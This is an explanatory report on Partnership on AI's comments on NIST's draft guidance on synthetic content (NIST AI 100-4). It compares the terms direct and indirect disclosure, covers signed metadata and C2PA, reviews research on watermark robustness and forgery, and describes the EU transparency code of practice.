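# Partnership on AI's Comments on NIST's Draft Guidance on Synthetic Content (NIST AI 100-4)

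## The NIST report, PAI and the 2024 consultation

NIST AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, is a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency for measurement and technical standards. It surveys ways software can record where an image, recording or text came from, mark it as AI-generated, or recognise it as AI-generated later. In the report, "synthetic content" means images, video, audio or text that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered, so a heavily edited photograph can count.

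NIST released a draft of NIST AI 100-4 for public comment on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 20 November 2024. It received close to fifty comments on the draft from companies, associations, nonprofits and individuals. Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit partnership of companies, civil society groups, academics and media organisations, submitted a five-page comment with eight recommendations.

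### The executive order and the timetable

The report began with Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. In section 4.5(a), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to report on synthetic content to the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary had to identify existing standards, tools, methods and practices, and describe what further "science-backed" ones might be possible. NIST took on the work and listed the subjects on its page about the assignment. They included authenticating content and tracking its provenance (its origin and editing history), labelling and detecting synthetic content, preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and testing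 software used for any of these purposes.

NIST (2023) first sought public input through a request for information dated 21 December 2023, which added practical questions to the order's list: how well labels survive manipulation of the content, whether small organisations can afford the techniques, how easily malicious actors can get round them, and what changes when anyone can download a model's weights. Responses were due by 2 February 2024. NIST logged PAI's response that day, and PAI posted it on its site on 7 February.

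NIST released the draft on 29 April with three companion documents, including a profile of generative AI risks. NIST (2024) set a comment deadline of 2 June and stated that responses to its earlier request had informed the draft. Any influence PAI's February response had would therefore already be in the draft that PAI commented on in June.

Sources give three dates for the comment. NIST logged it as received on 2 June, the last permitted day. PAI's website dates it 3 June in the *Policy Submission* list and 6 June in the resource-library entry for *PAI's comments on NIST AI 100-4, Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). The website dates are best read as posting dates, and the comment was on time.

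NIST's editorial review board approved the final text on 18 November 2024. NIST issued it on 20 November, as the law firm Covington & Burling reported in *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order*. That same day, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, opened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. Synthetic content was one focus of the meeting and, according to NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*, a priority for the institute.

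### What standing the report has

NIST AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), is a non-binding overview of technical approaches, with "issues for consideration" for each and a review of how people test them. It largely excludes educational, regulatory and market-based approaches. NIST cautions that nobody has yet fully examined how well many of the techniques work, that most may be years away from wide deployment on mobile devices, and that none is a comprehensive solution on its own. Because the report is not binding, its influence depends on people adopting its vocabulary and distinctions when they write standards, policies or laws, which is one reason an organisation might comment on its terminology.

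On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the report. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The report never had legal force, and it remains a published NIST document that anyone can use. The revocation did affect PAI's recommendations about what NIST should study afterwards and with whom, because these depended on a presidential mandate that ended two months after the report was published. NIST could settle PAI's recommendations about the report's wording at publication in November 2024.

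### Watermarks, metadata and detection

NIST divides the technical methods into provenance data tracking, which records where content came from and what happened to it, and synthetic content detection, which assesses whether content is synthetic.

A watermark is provenance information built into the content itself, in the pixels of an image or the choice of words in a text. Some watermarks are visible (overt), such as the agency name printed across a stock-photo preview, while others are patterns that only a detector can read (covert).

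Metadata is descriptive information that accompanies the content without being part of it, such as the date, time and location that a phone stores with a photograph. The person or program that writes metadata can sign it cryptographically, which lets a recipient check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes an open specification for signed metadata.

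A detector can look for either sort of record, such as a covert watermark in an image, or work without any record. For example, an analyst at a social media company might run a suspicious video through a classifier that looks for traces the generating software left behind.

NIST acknowledges that the categories overlap. A covert watermark, for example, is useless without a detector. NIST also suggests combining methods, because a robust watermark is likely to stay in an image as it moves between platforms, while signed metadata can carry more detail for the recipients it reaches.

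### PAI and its Framework

PAI gathers views from its partners and others, turns them into guidance and promotes it. It describes itself as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. At the time of the comment it had over 100 partner organisations in 14 countries; by June 2025 it counted nearly 130 in 15 countries (Partnership on AI, 2025). It states in its submissions that they do not reflect the view of any particular partner.

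PAI came to the consultation with guidance of its own, *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), known as the Framework. PAI published it on 27 February 2023 after feedback from more than 100 stakeholders around the world. It consists of 20 numbered practices, a few for everyone and the rest for three audiences:

- builders, who make the technology and infrastructure (toolmakers, open-source developers, academic researchers, app stores);
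- creators, from large production companies to hobbyists, activists and satirists;
- distributors and publishers, meaning broadcasters and other media institutions as well as online platforms.

An organisation can belong to more than one audience, as a social media platform usually does.

The practices cover consent, disclosure and transparency. PAI expects creators to be open about how they obtained informed consent from the people shown in manipulated content, with an exception for reasonable artistic, satirical or expressive uses. It also expects media institutions to get the subject's consent to distribute the content, even if the subject already agreed to its creation. Builders, creators and distributors should all help signal that content is synthetic, either directly to the audience or through information embedded in the file. Builders should also explain what their tools can do and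 what risks they carry, and both builders and distributors should publish a policy on synthetic media and try to enforce it.

PAI wrote the Framework for audiovisual media and left synthetic text largely aside, whereas the NIST report includes text. NIST describes a pipeline of creation, publication and consumption, and notes that most of its measures address creation and consumption. Nine of PAI's 20 practices are for distributors, who are in the middle of that pipeline. PAI therefore came to the draft having worked mostly on conduct, much of it the conduct of platforms and publishers, while NIST was cataloguing techniques.

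The Framework is voluntary. Organisations that formally support it join a community of practice and contribute a case example or analysis each year, and PAI states that it "will not be auditing or certifying organizations". Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* gives the number of supporters as 18. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) draws lessons from 11 applications of the Framework, grouped around consent, disclosure and the difficulty of telling harmful uses from creative ones. On 19 November 2024, the day before NIST's final report, Partnership on AI (2024) released five more case studies, with participation from Meta, Microsoft, Truepic, Thorn and researchers at Stanford. These cases are useful for learning what practitioners find hard, but they are much weaker as evidence that supporters follow the Framework,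 because they depend heavily on organisations' accounts of their own work and PAI does not certify compliance.

Truepic, which sells image-authentication technology, and Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual exploitation, both support PAI's Framework but also sent NIST their own comments on the draft.

### The eight recommendations

PAI arranged its comment under four headings. In it, direct disclosure means a signal that the audience sees or hears, such as a label, and indirect disclosure means one that usually only software reads, such as a covert watermark or metadata.

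1. Terminology. PAI asked NIST to use "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure" consistently and keep them distinct (1a), and to amend the draft's Figure 1 so that it shows and explains the difference (1b).
2. Metadata. PAI wanted a separate and more detailed section on cryptographically signed metadata (2a). It also wanted a fuller breakdown of the types of metadata in one of the draft's charts, with the privacy, security, trustworthiness and management issues of each (2b).
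3. Social impact and testing. NIST should elaborate on the social challenges and opportunities of indirect disclosure, including where it might need other government agencies (3a). It should identify issues for further research and work where appropriate with ARIA, its new programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI (3b). And it should develop the draft's passage on "Trustworthiness and Integrity", for instance by comparing labels with other ways of giving audiences context (3c).
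4. Human or machine. NIST should refer to methods that show whether content comes from an authentic human, with an emphasis on privacy (4a).

Some of these requests are easier to check than others. A reader can see whether the final report has a separate section on signed metadata. Whether NIST "elaborated" enough on social challenges is a matter of degree, and a reader couldn't tell from the report alone whether NIST worked with ARIA.

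PAI presented the comment as a supplement to its February response and to a listening session it had convened so that its stakeholders could inform NIST's work. It said it would not repeat the content of either, so a topic's absence from these five pages is poor evidence of PAI's views. PAI made no recommendation on child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, though both were part of the assignment, and it took no position on whether watermarks should be mandatory. It did not name the Framework, but it said that the draft's terms mirrored language from its own work, and it linked to the first part of its glossary, *Building a Glossary for Synthetic Media Transparency Methods*, which covers indirect disclosure.

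### What other organisations asked for

Four other nonprofits with an interest in civil liberties, privacy or consumer policy commented on the same draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology, in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024), asked NIST to set out a multi-stakeholder process for using the techniques at scale, to say which companies should give independent researchers access to data, and to treat child sexual abuse material separately from non-consensual intimate images, because consent is hard to determine from an image. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) asked NIST to coordinate with other federal agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission on its proposed impersonation rule, and to account for privacy and security in any technique it recommended. The World Privacy Forum (2024) concentrated on metadata, which can carry identifiers, places and times through many systems at once.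 It also asked for attention to biometric data and human rights, codes of conduct in standards work, and research into how well the evaluation methods measure what they are meant to. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024) dealt mainly with the companion profile of generative AI risks, but recommended that both documents acknowledge the risks and limits of provenance tracking and encourage developers to weigh them against the benefits.

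The other four overlap most with PAI on privacy. Three of them pressed NIST on what provenance records can reveal about people, which is close to PAI's recommendations 2b and 3a, and the Future of Privacy Forum's request about other agencies is nearly the same as part of 3a. If the final report covers those subjects more fully, PAI's comment is only one of several possible reasons. The main requests of the other four do not include consistent use of "direct" and "indirect" disclosure, a separate section on signed metadata or proof of an authentic human. A change on one of these points would fit PAI's comment more closely, but it would not show that PAI caused it, because C2PA, Adobe and Truepic, which all work on signed metadata, had also written to NIST about the draft.

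## Direct and indirect disclosure: the terms and the labels people see

In its first two recommendations, PAI asked NIST to use the terms "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure" consistently (1a) and to show the difference between them in Figure 1 (1b). Direct disclosure means signals that the audience sees or hears, and indirect disclosure means signals that usually only software reads.

NIST introduced the terms direct and indirect disclosure on page 5 of the draft, at the start of Section 3. It listed three common ways of telling an audience directly how AI was used: content labels (tags, warnings before or during a video, a different typeface for generated text), visible watermarks, and disclosure fields such as disclaimers and acknowledgments. Indirect techniques "require active effort to detect", and NIST's examples were covert watermarks, digital fingerprints and embedded metadata.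 A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from the content. It is stored in a database so that other files can be checked against it later.

PAI welcomed this passage but criticized what followed. In the watermarking sections, NIST wrote of "overt" and "covert" watermarks instead of direct and indirect disclosure, and it defined neither kind of disclosure in the glossary. According to its caption, Figure 1 divided the field differently, into provenance data tracking and synthetic content detection.

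Partnership on AI's reason was that audiences see labels, which are often based on metadata or covert watermarks they don't see. PAI wanted NIST to describe this relationship wherever it was relevant, especially when assessing the technical methods, and not only in the "Additional Issues for Consideration" sections. If PAI is right, this changes what counts as success for an engineer, because a watermark can survive compression and score well in detection tests but still achieve little if no platform runs the detector or the resulting label misleads people.

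There is a reasonable case against insisting on the terms, though. "Overt" and "covert" describe a watermark exactly, while "indirect disclosure" covers several techniques that fail in different ways. Some hidden signals also serve purposes other than labeling. In their analysis of PAI's first case studies, Leibowicz and Cardona describe Adobe's work on a "Do Not Train" tag in the metadata of creators' content. The tag is an instruction to AI developers, and an audience may never need to know about it.

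### How the definitions moved

PAI had not always used the terms in the same way. Its February 2023 Framework defined direct disclosure as "viewer or listener-facing" and gave content labels, context notes, watermarking and disclaimers as examples. It defined indirect disclosure as "embedded", with examples including C2PA provenance records, file metadata, traceable elements in training data and outputs, the composition of pixels, and single-frame disclosure statements in videos. These definitions can overlap, since a logo burned into the corner of a picture is both viewer-facing and embedded.

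Partnership on AI's later glossary defines indirect disclosure by its audience. Such a disclosure "is not user facing" and typically informs the organisations that develop, create or distribute content. The glossary has no date, but Leibowicz and Cardona linked to it on 12 March 2024, so it predates NIST's draft. PAI wrote it after seven workshops with 18 organisations. Some of PAI's partners called the same techniques "provenance methods", but PAI preferred "indirect disclosure" because the phrase emphasises the goal of transparency. PAI acknowledged that these disclosures do not always lead to transparency for audiences.

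PAI now placed both invisible and visible watermarks under indirect disclosure, its heading for signals that are not user-facing. This is awkward because PAI describes visible watermarks as ones that people can see or hear without a detector. Its position had probably changed less than its headings. In 2023 PAI already counted steganographic marks (marks hidden inside the content) as indirect, and it seems to have used "watermarking" mainly for visible marks.

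NIST's draft avoided the problem by classifying visible watermarks as direct disclosure and covert ones as indirect disclosure. PAI was therefore asking NIST to keep a distinction that NIST had drawn more clearly than PAI had.

| Document | Visible watermark | Hidden watermark | Detection from traces in the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI's Framework, February 2023 | Direct | Indirect, as a steganographic mark | Under neither term |
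| PAI's glossary, by March 2024 | Indirect, as a type of watermark | Indirect | A separate category |
| NIST's draft, April 2024 | Direct | Indirect | Under neither term |
| NIST's final report, November 2024 | Direct, as a type of label | Indirect | Indirect |

PAI and NIST still disagree about whether detection is a form of indirect disclosure. PAI defines indirect disclosure as something a person or tool applies on purpose, whereas detection relies on cues that nobody meant to leave. In its final report, NIST includes detection among the indirect methods, reasoning that it also produces machine-readable data that somebody must present to people. NIST's grouping suits a platform, which may have to turn either kind of result into a label. PAI's distinction is more useful to whoever writes the label, because it separates a record ("the tool that made this image marked it as AI-generated")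 from an estimate ("our software judges this image likely to be AI-generated").

Watermark detectors and classifiers that examine the picture itself both make mistakes, but they differ most clearly when the result is negative. A platform that finds no watermark learns little, because the generator may never have added one. A classifier's negative result is still an estimate of whether the picture is AI-generated, though it may be a poor one.

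### From a hidden mark to a label

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of a town hall on fire. As it makes the picture, the generator adjusts the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see, which is an indirect disclosure. The user crops the picture and posts it on a social media platform. The platform runs the matching detector on the upload and gets a score for how likely the pattern is to be present. The score passes the platform's threshold, so the platform shows the words "AI-generated" beneath the picture, which is a direct disclosure. A resident who was about to leave for an event at the town hall reads the label and still goes.

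Disclosure can fail before the picture leaves the user's computer. Watermarking software usually runs alongside the model rather than inside it, so, as NIST points out, anyone with the source code can disable it, typically without retraining the model. A user can also try to remove the mark afterwards. If someone forges the generator's mark on a genuine photograph of a fire, the photograph will be mislabeled even though every later step works as intended. If the generator records the picture's origin in metadata instead, the platform might strip it on upload, as many do to protect users' privacy.

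The platform must also be able to read the watermark. Some developers keep their detectors private, which makes it harder for an attacker to test altered images against them. A platform then depends on each developer for access and needs a different detector for each scheme. Without the right detector, it will miss even an intact watermark.

Even when software reads provenance data correctly, NIST notes, people do not necessarily see the result. Someone at the platform has to decide which results to show and in how much detail. Too much information confuses people, according to the studies NIST cites, and too little may leave them without enough context. A label that says only "AI-generated" leaves out the detector's score, so a borderline result looks the same as a strong one. People may also read "AI-generated" as "false", which NIST warns is a common and sometimes mistaken assumption.

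Two companies that host other people's content told PAI that more signals added when content is created would help them. TikTok said that wider use of provenance metadata or watermarks by the makers of generators "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". The dating app Bumble said the C2PA standard would solve its detection problems, but only with industry-wide support. Both companies are well placed to know what they lack, but they were predicting a benefit they had not measured.

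Some labels need no hidden signal. TikTok gives creators a switch to declare that their content is AI-generated. The BBC used AI face-swapping to keep people anonymous in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. It knew which faces were synthetic because it had changed them itself. The narrator told viewers at the start, and a caption appeared whenever one of those people was on screen. PAI's description of direct disclosures as "drawn from" indirect ones therefore fits platforms, which receive files made by other people, better than broadcasters.

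A hidden signal can also be useful without a prominent label. Respeecher, which makes voice-cloning software, reported that creators worry labels will break the illusion of a film or game. Leibowicz and Cardona still recommend labelling creative work, in a form that suits it. Their example is the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya*, whose makers put halos above the people they had disguised with AI.

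### What NIST changed

In the final report, NIST moved the terms direct and indirect disclosure from the opening of Section 3 to a new Section 3.3, "Labels and User Perception", which comes after the sections on watermarking, metadata and detection. There, NIST writes that provenance information in machine-readable form is "sometimes referred to as indirect disclosures" and that labels are "sometimes referred to as direct disclosures". The glossary still has no entry for either term.

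In recommendation 1a, PAI asked NIST to use the terms throughout the report, but NIST kept them only as alternative names in a single section. NIST came much closer to PAI's reason for the request, which was that engineers should assess hidden methods with the eventual audience in mind. NIST now states that helping to produce labels people can understand is "often the end goal" of metadata, covert watermarks and detection. It also calls for more research on how people of different backgrounds interact with this information, and expects the results to inform the design of both the labels and the "technical interventions that feed into the labels".

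PAI had hoped to see that idea in the technical sections too. NIST mostly kept it in Section 3.3, with a few references to it from other sections. In the metadata section, for instance, NIST discusses files that someone has signed with a certificate they made themselves. It says the software that shows the result to a user would need to make clear that the signer may not be who they claim to be, and it refers the reader to a passage in 3.3 on communicating uncertainty.

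The final version also covers labels more broadly than the draft. NIST now distinguishes overt watermarks (including audible background noises), other labels within the content, and disclosures in the surrounding interface, such as a notice on a social media page. The direct techniques in the draft all told an audience how AI had been used, but the final list includes symbols for provenance data that demonstrates authenticity, so a label can also help show that a photograph is real. NIST adds that consensus appears limited on how to design labels and how effective they can be.

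The final report has a new Figure 1, which shows the pipeline from creation to consumption. The consumption box includes audiences "interpreting or acting on any accompanying disclosures or labels". The division into provenance data tracking and detection has moved to Figure 2. Neither the captions nor the text explaining the figures mentions direct or indirect disclosure, so NIST appears not to have taken up recommendation 1b, although Figure 1 does place disclosures at the point where an audience encounters them.

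### The case studies NIST cited

NIST draws on PAI's work in Section 3.3.2, where it cites case studies that organisations wrote about applying the Framework. The three it highlights describe how OpenAI used a classifier to detect images from its DALL·E generator, the BBC combined spoken and on-screen disclosures, and Adobe built C2PA into its Firefly image generator. NIST cautions readers that these accounts are self-reported.

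It nevertheless takes several lessons from them. The style of a label matters, and its effect can depend on the medium and the use. A news video with AI-generated elements may serve its audience better with both audio and visual labels. Developers may be able to limit the risks of a new provenance method by giving it to trusted users first. Labelling may involve trading accuracy and reliability against openness and accessibility. How creators and distributors should share the work of labelling is an open question.

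These are sensible hypotheses, but there is little evidence for them. For example, Leibowicz and Cardona describe what the BBC did but don't report whether viewers noticed or understood the captions. Among the participants, OpenAI was concerned that policymakers and the public might be overconfident about provenance signals. Adobe expected minor AI edits to become so common that both the presence and the absence of a label would change in meaning.

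The citation shows that NIST used PAI's work, but not that the June comment had any effect. PAI had published the cases in March 2024, before NIST released the draft, and did not mention them in the comment. Leibowicz and Cardona had also written that PAI would share the lessons with the safety institute at NIST, so NIST could also have learned about the cases that way.

### What PAI concluded from later cases

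PAI devoted the five cases it published in November 2024 to direct disclosure, which it considered underexplored. They came too late to influence NIST's final text. In PAI's summaries, Meta described changing its labels after user feedback, Microsoft and LinkedIn described giving people detailed context about media, and Truepic described authenticating images of cultural heritage in conflict zones. Thorn and researchers at Stanford wrote about AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a problem that labels do little to address.

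The main difficulty Partnership on AI (PAI) identifies in *Towards Responsible AI Content* is that a label disclosing only AI involvement becomes less informative as AI becomes part of ordinary editing. PAI therefore wanted a better definition of "material" uses of AI, those that affect the content's meaning. User research in the cases suggested that content about elections and current events would qualify, as would photorealistic content and edits that show a person saying something they never said. Colour correction and noise reduction usually would not, although PAI notes that changing a politician's skin colour is technically a colour correction and clearly matters.

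NIST cites an academic analysis that makes a related distinction between labels that describe a process ("AI-generated") and labels that warn of an impact ("deceptive"). PAI's test combines the two by using the likely effect on meaning to decide when a process label should be prominent.

PAI doubted that anyone could write a complete definition. As a fallback, it proposed attaching indirect disclosures to all media, whether or not AI was involved, so that audiences could use the context to judge for themselves. That would avoid leaving a few companies to decide which edits matter. PAI uses the town hall fire to illustrate how such context could help. However, the proposal depends heavily on the chain described above, because the resident benefits only if the signal survives and the platform shows it. It also leaves more interpretation to the resident, which may be why PAI paired it with a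 call for better-funded and better-coordinated public education.

PAI also called for a consistent visual language for disclosures. It suggested either wider adoption of Content Credentials or a new standards process at a body such as NIST. Content Credentials is a system built on the C2PA standard that shows people a file's origin and edits. PAI also asked for measures against child sexual abuse material when developers build, deploy and host models.

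In June 2025, Partnership on AI issued recommendations based on cases from all 18 supporters, which it acknowledged was a limited sample. It advised organisations to use "contextual disclosures (not just binary labels)" that give details such as the creator, source and model while preserving privacy. It recommended prominent labels for high-risk content and subtler ones for lower-risk content. PAI also asked for industry-wide thresholds for material edits, so the question it had raised in November was still open. It urged policymakers to consider strict disclosure requirements for synthetic media in elections, a firmer position than any in its comment to NIST.

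The 2025 recommendations do not use the terms "direct disclosure" and "indirect disclosure," although PAI refers readers to its glossary. The terms may be hard to apply to newer designs. For example, PAI wants platforms to share a standard signal, such as Adobe's "Cr" icon, that viewers can click for more information. The metadata behind the icon is an indirect disclosure until a viewer opens it, when it becomes a direct one.

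## Watermarks and signed metadata

The second part of the comment by Partnership on AI (PAI) covers the hidden records that platforms use to make labels. PAI asked for a separate, fuller section on signed metadata (2a) and a closer analysis of the metadata types in a chart on page 16 of the draft (2b). It reasoned that people were already discussing signed metadata as a tool in its own right, so NIST should cover both the limitations and the opportunities of signed metadata and explain how it could complement broader standards.

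### One photograph, signed and checked

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the town hall with a camera that follows the C2PA specification. The camera stores the time, the place and its model name with the picture. It then computes a hash of the picture and this metadata. Changing even one pixel later would produce a different hash.

A hash gives little protection by itself, because whoever alters the picture can compute a new hash and replace the old one. So the camera also signs the hash, using a secret number called a private key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The camera attaches the signature to the picture, along with a certificate in which a certificate authority (an organisation that checks identities) vouches that the public key belongs to the camera's maker.

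When a picture editor at a newspaper crops the photograph, the pixels change, so the camera's signature no longer matches the file. An editing program that supports C2PA adds a record that the picture is a cropped version of the camera's original, then signs the new version with its own key.

When a reader opens the cropped photograph in a viewer that can check it, the viewer recomputes the hash, tests the newest signature with the public key, and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list of authorities considered reliable. If everything matches, the reader can see which make of camera took the picture and that someone cropped it. If a prankster has since pasted in flames but kept the old records, the hash won't match and the viewer will report a change. If the prankster deleted the records instead, the viewer has no records to check.

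NIST compares a signature to notarisation because it shows that the signer attested to the metadata at a certain time, but not that the metadata is true. Even the time may be wrong, since a camera set to the wrong date will sign that date. AI software inside the camera may have altered the image before the camera signed it. Someone can also present a correctly signed photograph of a real fire as a fire in another town.

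Signing metadata makes changes to it detectable but leaves it readable. For example, if a signed photograph's metadata includes where it was taken, anyone who receives the file can see the location. PAI's glossary is therefore misleading when it describes signed metadata as "stored using secure encryption", as is the similar language in NIST's draft.

### What NIST added on signatures and C2PA

The draft already had a subsection on signatures, 3.1.2.1, but it was only three paragraphs long. NIST wrote there that a signature "can provide confidence about the contents of the metadata", which blurs the difference between unaltered metadata and accurate metadata. The next subsection did little more than mention C2PA.

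In the final report, NIST explains signatures in 3.1.2.2, describes C2PA in 3.1.2.3 and covers the security of signing in 3.1.2.5. NIST also now states outright that a signature cannot verify accuracy. These changes give PAI most of what it wanted from 2a, although the material is spread over three metadata subsections. Makers of signing technology also commented on the draft, and they had at least as much reason to ask for this material.

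Most of the problems in section 3.1.2.5 concern the people and organisations involved rather than the cryptography itself. Certificate authorities differ in how much proof of identity they require. Attackers occasionally break into one and can then issue valid certificates in false names. Websites face the same risk, but NIST considers it harder to manage for signed content, partly because it is less clear what to do about expired or revoked certificates. A photograph may still be circulating years after its certificate expires.

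Private keys also need protection. A camera often works offline, so its maker has to put the key inside it, where a thief might extract it. Photographers who want to sign in their own names must obtain certificates and protect their own keys, or trust someone else to do so. NIST was unsure whether the existing certificate authority system, built mainly for websites, could handle so many individuals, and how many the cost would deter.

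C2PA combines these elements in a free specification for images, audio and video, with open-source tools. Older formats such as EXIF, which cameras use, and IPTC, which news organisations use, do not specifically provide for signed metadata. But in November 2024 C2PA's central trust list was still unfinished, and the main assessment of the harms C2PA might cause was its own. NIST recommended further threat evaluations and "red teaming", in which testers play the attacker. It noted that some outside experts had raised concerns about the specification's security and complexity.

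Signed metadata also raises privacy concerns. C2PA recommends that tools record metadata only when users opt in and that users control what it contains, but nobody can force toolmakers to follow this advice. If the metadata points to a web address for further information, the owner of that address may be able to track who checks the file.

NIST also worried that freelancers and eyewitnesses, who often supply pictures to media organisations, are less likely to have signing tools. Elsewhere, NIST suggests that once provenance data is widespread, its absence could itself become a signal. If so, an eyewitness could come under suspicion because their phone was too old to sign a genuine picture.

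### The chart that disappeared

In the draft's chart, NIST listed five common types of metadata. Applied to the town hall photograph, they look like this:

| Type | What the draft included | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | File type, author, title, language, date | The photographer's name |
| Structural | How the parts of a compound object fit together | The picture's place in a series |
| Administrative | Source, ownership, copyright, licensing | The newspaper's right to print it |
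| Technical | File type, size, resolution, compression | Width and height in pixels |
| Provenance | Origins, ownership, changes, versions | The record of the crop |

PAI wanted NIST to analyse each type of metadata under the four headings NIST had used for metadata issues in general: privacy, security, trustworthiness and integrity, and management and quality. Recommendation 2b in effect asked for twenty separate analyses. These could have been useful to, for example, a photographer working under a repressive government, who needs to know which metadata is dangerous to include, such as a name, and which is safe, such as the width in pixels.

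The chart was a poor basis for careful analysis, though, because file type appears under two headings and ownership under two others. Any careful analysis would have been repetitive or required redrawing the categories first.

NIST removed the chart from Section 3.1.2 and did not move it to an appendix. Appendix C covers uses of watermarks and current provenance initiatives, including PAI's Framework, while Appendix A.3 lists metadata standards. The final report instead organizes the issues by theme, with separate subsections on privacy, security and scale. NIST therefore did not adopt 2b, but it left part of the question to future researchers, suggesting that they study which information is worth recording in which contexts and how to balance complete metadata against privacy, file size and complexity.

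### PAI's position on watermarks

PAI's comment contains very little about watermarks. PAI's position comes mainly from the Framework, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023). Under practice 6 of the Framework, PAI asks builders to make "best efforts" to apply indirect disclosures when they write code, assemble datasets, train models and apply software. The disclosures should be accurate and resist manipulation and forgery. PAI adds that making them durable is "an open challenge where research is ongoing".

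In the more ambitious Practice 8, PAI asks builders to research, develop and deploy technologies that keep a durable record that content is synthetic, such as a watermark or cryptographically bound provenance. People should be able to find the record, it should preserve privacy, and builders should make it available to the wider community as open source.

Openness and durability can conflict, because an open detector also helps attackers. Partnership on AI acknowledges this in its glossary, which describes open detectors as more accessible and closed ones as harder to exploit. It favours something in between. The "best efforts" standard in practice 6 was reasonable for a problem that nobody had solved, but it also makes the practice difficult to violate.

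### Watermark robustness in 2024

NIST rewrote the watermarking section as well. The draft version covered trade-offs, tampering, trust and scale in one subsection and had no heading for privacy. The final report has separate subsections on trade-offs, robustness and security, scale, and privacy, and it discusses watermark removal and forgery separately.

One common method of watermarking text shows why robustness is difficult. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software uses the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the model more likely to choose a green token. A detector that knows the sorting rule counts the green tokens.

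If the lists are equally long, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green tokens is more than five standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-token text with the same proportion has 14 green tokens, but about one in 17 unmarked texts of that length would have at least that many. Rewording also weakens the pattern, as does a prompt with only one sensible answer, because the model then has no choice of words.

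Images offer more room for a watermark, but repeating the mark throughout the picture to make it harder to erase leaves less room for other information, such as the name of the model. Changing the picture more strongly creates more room, but people may notice the change.

In its draft, NIST described attacks on more robust watermarks, such as cryptographic ones, as comparatively difficult. In its final assessment, NIST was more pessimistic and said that researchers had consistently been able to remove most current watermarks.

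- For images, they had proved mathematically that removal is possible whenever the marked picture stays close to an unmarked original. Marks built into the generation process might be more secure, though researchers had removed some of those too.
- For text, rewording substantially reduced detection in short passages but had only a slight effect beyond about 400 words in practical tests.
- Audio and video had received much less study.

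Watermarks could also be forged. Researchers produced forgeries of some text watermarks that detectors attributed to the wrong model 80% of the time. Forged image watermarks reduced detectors' performance by roughly 5 to 20%, depending on the method.

Watermarks can still be useful despite these results. The proofs about text depend on assumptions about an attacker's resources and skill, and NIST left open how much the effort required would deter malicious users. Another mathematical result shows that detection improves exponentially with the number of independent samples from the same source, so a platform investigating an account with hundreds of posts has a much better chance of detection than a reader with a single paragraph.

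The new privacy subsection warns that personal information is much harder to remove from a covert watermark than from metadata, which platforms often strip. A covert watermark is designed to survive, and the file's owner may not know it is there. This warning applies directly to PAI's aim of durable marks.

### The European code of practice

Since then, the European Union has turned many of these ideas into obligations. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

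Independent experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) to help companies comply, and published the final text on 10 June 2026. They concluded that in most cases no single marking technique could meet all four requirements. This is an expert judgement, not a new measurement, but it suggests that the weaknesses NIST described remained. Signatories must generally use both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

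Partnership on AI (PAI) took part in the working groups and, in spring 2026, supported three layers in *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice*: watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints. PAI wanted the experts to drop a layer only after an independent evaluation of how well the marks worked and how they affected privacy. In the final code, fingerprinting is optional. Signatories must test their marks against ordinary changes such as cropping and compression, and against deliberate attacks. But this falls well short of the evaluation PAI wanted, because signatories may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, outside testers are optional, and the measures on reliability and robustness set no maximum error rate.

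The final code came closer to what PAI wanted on access to detectors. PAI had recommended tiered access to detectors that look for unintended traces of AI generation, because bad actors can learn to evade a tool that everyone can use. The code makes these detectors optional and lets signatories restrict the results to verified experts. Detectors for deliberate marks must be free, and open to the public wherever the public may encounter the content, although companies may limit access to the less reliable detectors for text watermarks.

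Signatories must record in the signed metadata whether content is AI-generated or manipulated. The experts encourage them to add the names of the system and its provider, and to leave out private information. If personal details are necessary, or a user asks for them, they should preferably go in a separate field. PAI asked NIST for a finer division in recommendation 2b, but this one addresses the same problem, since a platform could in principle discard the personal field and keep the AI record. The code only encourages platforms to preserve these records.

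PAI's sharpest criticism concerned model-level marking. Many companies build products on other developers' models, so a mark applied by the model's developer could cover all of those products. CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content* reports that, in the first draft, the experts expected model providers to apply such marks. The second draft appeared on 5 March 2026, and Agence Europe summed up the change in its headline, *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. Participants had until 30 March to respond, according to the European Commission.

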